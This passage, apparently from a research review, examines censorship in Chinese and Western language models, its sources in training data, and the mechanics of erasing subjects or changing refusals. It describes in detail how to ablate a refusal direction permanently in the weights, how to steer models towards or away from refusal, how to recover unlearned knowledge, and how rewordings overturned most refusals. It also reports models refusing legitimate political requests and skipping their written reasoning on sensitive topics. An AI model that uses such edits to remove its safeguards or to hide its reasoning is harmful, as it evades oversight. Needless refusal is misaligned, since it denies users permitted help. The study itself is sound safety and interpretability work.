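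Liu and colleagues consider three explanations for such broad refusal: companies' incentive to block too much, spillover from safety training, and the influence of training data. Their experiment can't distinguish between them. Broad refusal has a disadvantage for the state, because officials who let people complain on social media learn from the complaints.

Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Chinese. The effect of organizing hardly changed, at 29 points, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to about 20. One reason is that the models more often avoided helping by deflecting, which they did in 23% of their Chinese answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. They recommended official channels or hedged until little help remained. Counting deflections as non-compliance widens the gap again but does not fully restore it.

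The experiment shows which requests the models treat differently, but not why. Organizing a petition is more dangerous in Guangzhou than in Toronto, so a model might refuse partly because of the risk to the person asking. The four Chinese models were tested through their companies' services, and Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a filter as refusals, so the 86% does not measure trained-in refusals alone. Two AI reviewers sorted the answers, although they agreed closely with human coders on a sample of 480.

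A fifth, preliminary test measured how well the refusals held up when requests were reworded. A program made up to 64 attempts at rewording each request the models had refused. The Chinese models ended up complying with 74.5% of the requests they had at first refused in English.

### Approved-narrative answers in Qwen

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared four of Alibaba's Qwen models from three generations. Frank ran downloaded copies, so no company filter could affect the answers. Frank gave each model 16 prompts in Chinese, one accusatory and one provocative on each of eight subjects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every answer that was not a refusal from 1 (a neutral account) to 5 (pure official talking points).

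| Model | Released | Refusals out of 16 | Average approved-narrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 (6%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that Alibaba's models have moved from refusals to the approved narrative, but the evidence for a trend is weak. Refusals went from one to four to none, the models differ in size, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock replies that Gemini also marked as resembling refusals. All the scores came from one AI judge, Gemini, which has a known bias. On a different set of 96 answers, it classified 43 as evading in the Communist Party's favour, and a human rater agreed on only 14.

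The evidence is much clearer that Qwen's models mostly answered with the official line in every generation. Every model in the study scored about 1 on matching questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, so Gemini did not give high scores to everything. Human raters reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers from four models, half of them from copies with an irrelevant internal edit that changed nothing. They found official propaganda in 94% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 78% of those from a small DeepSeek-R1 model. The raters did not check the 5.00 scores for Qwen3.5.

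The same review shows how much Chinese models differ. GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was accurate in 88% of its answers and never gave propaganda. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was accurate in only 34% and evasive in 59%. The raters found no refusals from DeepSeek-R1, although the automatic count had recorded two in 16, so the number of refusals can depend on how a refusal is defined.

Language made a large difference here too. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused Chinese prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers show that it had the information. Frank's experiments on the models' internals also suggest that most of them retain the facts they withhold.

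Frank also screened 46 models with 32 prompts about China and 32 about comparable Western events, a larger set than in an earlier, misleading trial. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four censored the Chinese subjects much more than the Western ones. The gap was 74 percentage points for both Baidu's Ernie and Qwen3-8B, 38 for Amazon's Nova, and 21 for a model from the Chinese company Meituan. It was only 9 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2, although a later Kimi was among the models that refused often in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Frank's prompts are mostly about events and leaders, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity.

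Later tests support the view that refusal is often a minor part of the censorship, though it isn't disappearing everywhere. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, but DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes." Telling a model that it was working for a US company generally made its answers less favourable to China, so a single score can't describe how a model will behave for every customer.

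In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported on research into Qwen. People have downloaded Qwen more than three billion times, and American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use it. According to CBS, the model doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 Hong Kong protests and has "no memory of Tiananmen Square". The quoted claim is probably wrong if taken literally, since Casademunt and colleagues got correct answers from Qwen3.

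Later that month, Interpretic AI released measurements of a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.8-27B, of which it publishes an altered version. The company asked the original model Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and an AI judge found censorship in 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (86.7%). The site anoni.net reports these figures in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) and its Chinese-language edition, and had found no independent replication by the start of November. Interpretic AI did not name the judge, and it benefits from a high figure because it offers its altered model as the remedy.

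### Models made outside China

American models also refuse more when the subject is an authoritarian government. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the Board made seven requests in English as a user in Australia, including requests for a critical pamphlet, a limerick and reasons to join a protest. The models were much more willing to criticize authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan and Britain than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey, where the law punishes such criticism. Claude wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader.

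The Board could not determine the cause, but suggested that the models might have absorbed biases from their training data or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. Seven requests are also too few to show how far the pattern extends.

The American models in Liu and colleagues' experiment behaved similarly. They refused almost no requests set outside China and almost none for things a user would do alone, so the published averages imply that they refused roughly 45% of requests to organize people in China. These refusals may have been meant to protect the user, who claimed to be a citizen acting there. That explanation fits the Board's results less well, because its user was in Australia and ran much less risk by mocking a foreign king.

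Training data offer another explanation, which Hannah Waight and colleagues examined in *State media control influences large language models*. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government, and about 199,000 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long matching passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of them by blocking those sites.

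Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media text in commercial models. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2 further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on a random sample of other Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said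 yes, while the model trained on scripted articles said no and cited the "people's democracy". Llama 2 is a small, old model trained on little Chinese text, so the effect on a large commercial model could be much weaker.

The last of six studies by Waight and colleagues covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that the results of each study could have other explanations. But together the six studies make a good case that state media influence models whose developers were not instructed by any state. The researchers believe that this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

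Waight and colleagues did not show that state media caused the refusals that the Oversight Board saw. They measured how favourably models write, mostly in the language of the country concerned, whereas the Board measured whether models comply with requests in English. A model may learn to praise a leader from newspaper articles that do so, but those articles contain no examples of a chatbot refusing a request.

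### Telling deliberate restriction from inherited bias

There is direct evidence that Chinese companies restrict their models on purpose. The law requires it, and the regulator reports on its enforcement. According to Pan and Xu, the regulator announced after a 2025 campaign that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. It remains uncertain how much of a particular model's behaviour comes from such measures.

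Bias from state media should be strongest in the language those media use, so comparing a model's answers across languages can help show where its bias comes from. Pan and Xu counted refusals and found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question. Lim and Röttger (2026) measured bias in what American and Chinese models wrote about 60 political issues, using 36,000 prompts. They found that language mattered more than origin on issues related to China. Both results make sense if refusals come mostly from companies' deliberate training, while much of the bias comes from the text that models everywhere learn from. Ozerov found that most models were more favourable to China in Chinese, but that the difference was much larger in Chinese models, so deliberate training may also depend on language.

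The clue isn't always reliable. In *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. The answers in Chinese and Danish openly discussed the state's management of public opinion, while the English answer stayed closer to the leadership's priorities. A slanted answer also doesn't necessarily mean that a model was censored. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found clear ideological differences even among American models.

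A model can also inherit restrictions from another model. Aleph Alpha found the Communist Party's line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chip company Nvidia. According to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha links this to about 3,500 training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million in total. If that is right, less than 0.04% of the data had a noticeable effect. Retraining the model without those examples could test Aleph Alpha's interpretation.

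Something similar may have happened with Mistral Medium, a French model. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked it about the camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, the model denied that the camps exist. It never did so in French or English, though there were far fewer of those answers. American models denied the camps in only 2 of 138 answers. They have presumably learned from much the same public Chinese text, so state media on the web can't easily account for Mistral's result. Training data from a Chinese model could, but nobody has shown that Mistral used any. Some of the denials were only the Chinese word for "no", and Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no can change the results substantially.

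The problem is more obvious for companies that build directly on Chinese models. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some models Japanese companies had made by retraining Chinese ones still gave answers that were politically correct by Beijing's standards. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's psychological defence agency (MPF), found that developers struggled to remove the official line from such models.

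## Finding a subject inside a model and erasing it

Developers who retrain a Chinese model to remove the official line change many weights at once, without learning which ones mattered. Interpretability researchers try to find the direction along which a model represents a subject, or a decision about that subject, and change only that. A censor could use the same method to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it.

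### Deriving a direction

Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. They choose one set of prompts that has the property they are interested in and another set that lacks it, run the model on both, and record the activations at one layer. They then average the activations in each set and subtract:

r = μ₁ − μ₀, v = r / ‖r‖

Here μ₁ is the average for prompts with the property and μ₀ is the average for the others. Dividing r by its length gives v, which has the same direction and length 1. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models this way, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions per model. They calculated a candidate direction for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the one that worked best on other instructions.

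Averaging cancels whatever varies at random within a set, but anything that differs consistently between the two sets ends up in the direction. In work on censorship, that may be the subject (Tiananmen, for example), a "sensitive" flag that the model also attaches to Tibet and Xinjiang, or the decision to refuse. Comparing questions about Tiananmen with questions about baking would mix all three, while using questions about other censored subjects as the comparison would isolate the subject better. A researcher could get closer to the decision to refuse by comparing sensitive questions that the model refuses with ones that it answers.

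Removing the decision to refuse should make a model answer, while removing the subject may leave it unable to identify what the question is about.

Frank derived a "political direction" from 24 questions on six subjects that China censors and 24 matched questions unrelated to the Communist Party. The direction could encode both the subject matter and a flag marking it as politically sensitive, but not necessarily a decision to refuse. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, also represents the two kinds of question differently, but never refused Frank's political prompts in English.

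### Why a perfect probe proves little

Researchers often check for a property with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts it from a model's activations. Frank trained linear probes, which draw a flat boundary through the space of activations, to tell the political prompts from the controls. The probes scored 100% in all nine models, at every layer Frank tried. These scores don't show that the models have a built-in detector for forbidden politics, because the same kind of probe also scored 100% at telling food from technology. Frank then assigned the labels "political" and "control" at random 200 times, and the probes for Qwen3-8B still scored 100% at almost every layer.

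In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie in a row, whatever their labels, and each further dimension allows one more point. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions and Frank had only 48 prompts, so a boundary exists for practically any labelling, including a meaningless one.

This freedom doesn't help a probe classify prompts outside its training set. When Frank tested on such prompts, probes trained on random labels were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. In a harder test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six subjects and tested it on questions about the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was between 93.8% and 100%, depending on the model. So the models represent something these subjects have in common.

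It is less clear what the probes detect. None of the control questions involved the Communist Party, so a probe that recognized Chinese politics in general, sensitive or not, could have passed. Adding harmless questions about Chinese politics to the controls would help settle this. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99%, which suggests that a model doesn't need training in Chinese censorship to represent the difference. Some of the accuracies are also inflated, because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. GLM-4's score falls from 94.8% to 78.8% when averaged over its middle layers.

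Frank also compared the political direction with a "safety" direction, derived from harmful and harmless requests. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. It was close to 0 in Qwen3-8B, Yi, Phi-4-mini and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, so at least along these directions, the models represent politics and danger separately. In GLM-4 it reached 0.93 at an early layer, but fell to 0.16 when Frank derived the political direction from a broader set of prompts. An earlier estimate for Yi used only eight pairs of safety prompts and gave 0.83, compared with 0.06 from 120 pairs. A direction therefore depends heavily on the prompts used to derive it, and a censor who chose them carelessly could edit something other than the intended subject.

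A censor also cannot derive a direction from one model and use it on every other model. Qwen3-8B's political direction was almost perpendicular to GLM-4's (cosine 0.004), and using it on GLM-4 did not noticeably reduce that model's refusals.

### Removing the direction

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a direction. Frank used the formula

h' = h − α(h·v)v,

where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength of the edit. The product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Steering usually adds the same amount to every activation, whereas this edit subtracts in proportion to what is there.

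A real activation has thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1. Then h·v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the part of h along v is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08). The result has no component along v, because 1.44 × 0.6 − 1.08 × 0.8 = 0.

A larger α doesn't remove the direction more thoroughly. Because v has length 1, the component that remains is h'·v = (1 − α)(h·v), which is negative for any α above 1 if it was positive before:

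| α | h' | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| 1 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.12, −3.16) | −2.6 |
| 8 | (−9.48, −15.64) | −18.2 |
| 20 | (−28.2, −40.6) | −49.4 |

At α = 2 the edit reverses the component. At α = 8 the reversed component is seven times as large as the original.

Even α = 1 can be too strong, because zero isn't necessarily neutral. Suppose political questions have an average component of 10 along v and harmless questions 8. The neutral point between them is 9, but the edit sets both to 0, far outside the model's normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a scale for such edits on which +1 is the normal activation, 0 is neutral and −1 is the normal activation for the opposite class. On that scale, the edit in this example is a dose of −9 for political questions. Dang and Ngo (2026) found in *Centered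 Ablation* that plain projection can also disturb text unrelated to the direction and, when it is too strong, make the model repeat itself.

Someone with the weights can make the edit permanent. If W is a weight matrix whose output becomes part of the activations, they replace it with

W' = (I − vvᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and vvᵀ picks out the part along v. For the direction above, I − vvᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (3, 1) again gives (1.44, −1.08). Arditi and colleagues showed that editing every matrix of this kind is equivalent to removing the direction at every layer while the model runs. The edit takes no further training, and the result is an ordinary set of weights with no extra component for a user to notice.

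The same formula can remove a restriction or a subject. The effect depends on what v represents, and the only way to find out is to read what the edited model writes.

### What Frank's ablations changed

Frank concludes that removing the political direction eliminated censorship in four models and produced accurate answers in three of them: GLM-4, the small DeepSeek-R1 model and Phi-4-mini. The published counts give this much weaker support than the wording suggests. Human raters classified 32 answers from this panel for each version of the edit:

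| Edit | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive in the Party's favour | Made up or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction removed | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety direction removed | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32 (46.9% to 53.1%), which could easily be chance. Including partly factual answers, the total rose from 20 to 24. But it rose to 25 when Frank removed the safety direction, so the edit aimed at politics did no better than the one aimed at safety.

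Frank has better evidence on refusals. Removing the political direction eliminated them, while removing directions for sentiment or formality, or a random one, changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points. But the three models in the panel had refused only two to five of 48 prompts before the edit. The result also depends on how narrow the direction is. Removing one derived only from Tiananmen prompts reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on that subject from nearly 100% to zero. Removing one derived from eight subjects reduced its refusals across those subjects only from 23.6% to about 18%. A censor, or someone undoing censorship, may therefore need a separate direction for each subject.

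Qwen3-8B responded very differently from the others. It stopped refusing but hardly ever answered correctly. It gave Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao invited criticism of the Party in the 1950s and then punished the critics. Frank writes that 72% of the answers contained wrong events or wrong dates, but the table gives 39% wrong events and 20% wrong dates, which add up to 59%. The total comes close to 72% only if it includes the 14% that were vague filler. Another 19% were garbled, and only one of the 96 answers was accurate.

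Frank's explanation is that the direction in Qwen3-8B carries facts about the subject as well as the flag, so removing the flag also damages the facts. The edit's strength could also be responsible. Frank tested Qwen3-8B with α at 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, but never at 1. All of these settings reverse the political signal instead of removing it, and garbled answers are an expected result of pushing activations too far. The table doesn't separate the errors by α, and Frank doesn't state the α used for the other models, so Qwen3-8B may differ from the rest partly because its edits were stronger.

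One result counts against this. When Frank removed the safety direction from Qwen3-8B, none of the 48 answers named a wrong event and only 6% gave a wrong date, which suggests that a strong edit alone doesn't make the model confuse Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. But the same α can produce edits of different sizes, because the size also depends on h·v, and prompts about politics may well extend further along the political direction than along the safety one. Repeating the test at α = 1, and then with edits of equal size along both directions, would show which explanation is right. Frank's follow-up with separate prompts doesn't help, because Qwen3-8B refused none of the test prompts even before the edit.

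If the errors do come from removing the subject, they could both help and hinder a censor. The edited model still writes fluently and shows no sign of refusing. A reader who asks about Tiananmen and gets Pearl Harbor will notice that something is wrong, but one who gets the right event with the wrong year may not. However, the censor can't control what the model makes up, and a model that replies with the wrong battle would do badly on the refusal test in China's national standard. To give the approved narrative about 1989, a model also has to recognize that the question is about 1989, and erasing the subject removes the cue it needs to do that.

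### Erasing a concept with a formula

If strength is the problem, a censor could use a method that calculates the smallest sufficient edit. *LEACE* (2023) does this in closed form, which means that a formula gives the answer directly, without any training. The user supplies activations with labels, such as 1 for "about Tiananmen" and 0 for everything else. The formula then finds the edit that makes the covariance between activations and labels zero while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change:

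h' = h − S⁺PS(h − μ)

The edit first subtracts the average activation μ, so that it works from the centre of the activations instead of from zero. S rescales the result so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part related to the label, and S⁺ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the average is already zero and the activations vary equally in every direction, S and μ drop out and the formula becomes plain projection, h' = h − (h·v)v. Real activations don't meet these conditions, so plain projection changes them more than it has to.

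*LEACE* also includes a simpler version for cases where the label of each text is known while the model runs. With two groups, it amounts to

h' = h − (z − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where z is the label (1 or 0) and p is the share of texts labelled 1. If half the texts are about Tiananmen, each group moves halfway towards the other and their averages coincide. The difference of means is thus exactly what this method removes.

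Once the covariance is zero, no linear probe can do better on those activations than one that always gives the same answer. But the activations can still contain a good deal of information about the subject. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the method removes at most one direction for a two-way label. Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If the activations for one subject are split evenly between −1 and +1 along some line, and those for everything else lie at 0, both averages are 0, but the distance from 0 identifies the subject perfectly. A linear probe can't use that distance, but the later layers of a language model can, because they aren't linear.

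If the edit only applies while the model runs, the facts stay in the weights, and switching the edit off makes them available again. Writing a projection into the weights is more permanent, because many different matrices lead to the same edited matrix and nobody can recover the original from it. But the same facts may still be stored elsewhere in the model, and anyone who has an unedited copy can still use that.

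### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the model's weights by further training. The simplest method, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. RMU, a widely used alternative, pushes the model's activations for such text towards a random vector while keeping those for other text close to what they were. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the model then behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted material.

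A model can meet that standard in its answers and still contain the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as a backbone that builds the internal representation and a decoder that turns it into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a subject can reduce what the output reveals to almost nothing, but the amount of information in the backbone doesn't depend on the decoder. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by experiment. Unlearning had shifted the model in a particular direction, and steering it back along that direction recovered some of the facts, even in languages other than the one used to find the direction.

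*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to unlearning. It counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights. RMU meets that standard, and the study's method of reading answers from a model's internals found no more of the erased knowledge than of facts the model had never known. The two views are compatible if some unlearning methods remove knowledge more thoroughly than others, or if some ways of reading a model are more sensitive. Failing to find a fact with one method doesn't prove that it is gone. The paper also accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of what unlearning removed.

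Fine-tuning can bring back an erased subject even when the training data is about something else. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined networks simple enough to trace how they encoded each piece of knowledge. The supposedly erased knowledge was still detectable in the weights and came back after training on other data, which tended to restore the original encoding. It isn't yet clear how far this applies to large models, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes the same problem in language models and attributes it mainly to harmless text whose syntax resembles that of the erased material. If a company erases a subject from a model before publishing its weights, customers could therefore restore it by accident while adapting the model to their own work.

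A model can also often infer an erased fact from related facts it still has. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses this by mapping the chains of facts that lead to the unwanted one and deleting the smallest set of facts that breaks every chain.

Researchers may be able to predict which facts leak after unlearning. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested unlearning on facts about Harry Potter and American senators. Before unlearning, the models recalled a fact more often if it had many connections to other facts, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning reversed this pattern. The researchers also tested whether the connections were a cause of these differences in recall, and they take the result as their main evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge and not just on the output. They built a model that predicts, before any unlearning,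 which prompts are likely to leak. A censor could use such predictions to find gaps in the unlearning, and an auditor could use them to decide what to ask.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

A developer who filters a subject out of the training data doesn't have to erase it from the model afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the total, without visible harm to the models' other abilities. A milder version dropped only those that a classifier also flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

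The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over ten times what earlier safeguards had survived. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though the same retraining quickly undid a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous subjects.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter more precise. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep biology intact. They hid only the medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents. In politics, this would allow a model to be trained on a biography of Hu Yaobang with the sentence about the protests blanked out. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with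 a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power.

These models often failed in obvious ways when asked about medicine. One wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria and then kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others gave coherent but false answers. A probe could still tell medical words from other words almost as well as in an unfiltered model, and Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with individual words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same refusal training, without refusing other questions noticeably more often. The model trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones.

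Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to recognize unfamiliar words rather than medicine itself. This would explain why the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a censor who filtered out both Tiananmen and Xinjiang could probably train a model to refuse both, but might find it hard to make it treat them differently.

Making a model ignorant of a subject also doesn't teach it an approved narrative. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false documents about the dangerous subject, but this barely slowed relearning and often raised the models' scores on questions about the true facts. They suspect that the documents were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief, and that the added familiarity with biology helped the models guess. State media repeat one version in much the same words, and Waight and colleagues did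 shift a model's answers by training it on scripted news. A censor who wants to replace the facts may do better with a consistent story than with assorted errors.

### How much retraining brings a subject back

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They also used medicine, removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the text, and trained on the rest. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, so the model repeatedly got worse at medicine while learning everything else. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, in millions of tokens:

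| Parameters | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of retraining needed by about 20, while unlearning after training added little. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, though Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. General ability fell slightly. Performance in biology fell more, but less than it did under RMU at this size.

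The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Two million tokens is roughly the text of fifteen books, and about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, but they were tested on whether they could answer specialist questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical prose. A model can probably pick up a field's vocabulary and style much faster than its facts, so the two results need not conflict. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well beyond the point in the table, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the one trained on filtered documents, but no worse than the one trained on filtered words.

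Medicine and biological weapons are also large fields that take a lot of text to learn, whereas the main facts of the 1989 crackdown fit on a few pages. Someone who has those pages can put them in the prompt instead of retraining the model, and the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues readily used facts supplied that way. For a narrow historical subject, filtering therefore works mainly on people who have no other source, which may be enough for a political censor.

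Finding every relevant passage before training starts is harder, because mentions of a famous event turn up in biographies, travel guides and film reviews in many languages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a method that tolerates missed passages. It reserves some of a model's weights for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as being about that subject change only those weights, and deletes them after training. Relevant text that the labelling missed also changed mostly the reserved weights, so deleting them can remove knowledge that a filter would have let through. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method was better than filtering at removing knowledge of biology while keeping other knowledge. A developer could also use it to keep the complete model and give everyone else the reduced one.

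All of these methods require a decision before or during the main training. Moonshot made a later and more limited removal in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to break into software had grown as a side effect of training on code. Moonshot removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. The new model appears to share its base with the earlier Kimi K3.

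Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test on real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and Kimi K3 33.3%. The removal therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill presumably comes from ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone who wanted the missing part could also use an open-weight model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

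Moonshot could measure the effect because it had trained the model both ways. An outsider with only the released weights would have seen that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessor and had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

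## Steering a model to refuse chosen subjects

Erasing a subject removes the model's knowledge of it, but a censor who only wants the model to decline questions can leave that knowledge in place and push the model towards refusal while it runs.

### The steering formula

Cyberey and Evans first remove the part of each activation that lies along the refusal direction, as in ablation, and then add a chosen amount of the direction back:

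h' = h − (h·v)v + λkv

The unit vector v is the refusal direction, and h is the activation, measured from the average for prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. The constant k is scaled so that λ = 1 puts the activation roughly where it would be for a prompt the model fully refuses. A negative λ lifts the restriction and a positive λ imposes one. At λ = 0, the edit only removes the activation's component along v, and the models then refused harmful requests about half the time.

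Take h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8) again, so that the removal leaves (1.44, −1.08), and let k = 5:

| λ | h' | Component along v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1.56, −5.08) | −5 |
| 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 |
| 1 | (4.44, 2.92) | 5 |

Every activation ends up with the component λk along the refusal direction, whatever its original component (here, 2.6). A request for a bread recipe therefore gets the same component as a request for a bomb recipe, and the model would probably refuse both.

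Cyberey and Evans tested eight small models with a direction derived from harmful and harmless instructions. They used a moderation model to estimate the probability that each answer was a refusal.

| Model | Harmless requests: unsteered → λ = 1 | Harmful requests: unsteered → λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.02 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.02 → 1.00 | 0.94 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.06 |
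| Qwen-7B | 0.02 → 0.99 | 0.94 → 0.16 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.03 → 0.98 | 0.76 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.11 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.01 → 0.69 | 0.66 → 0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.06 |

All the requests in that column were harmless, so the lower figure for Llama-2-7B means that steering was weaker there but just as indiscriminate.

The formula is much more useful for lifting restrictions than for imposing them. If a user asks for a bread recipe, steering the model towards compliance changes little because it would have answered anyway, but steering it towards refusal ruins the answer. A censor who wants the model to refuse only one subject therefore needs a way to leave its answers on other subjects unchanged.

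### Skipping the reasoning

Cyberey and Evans also found a direction that controls whether the small R1-derived models write out their reasoning. The models often skip this step on sensitive subjects, which Cyberey and Evans call "thought suppression". The 7-billion-parameter model left out its written reasoning on 75% of 1,455 sensitive prompts, compared with 5% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones.

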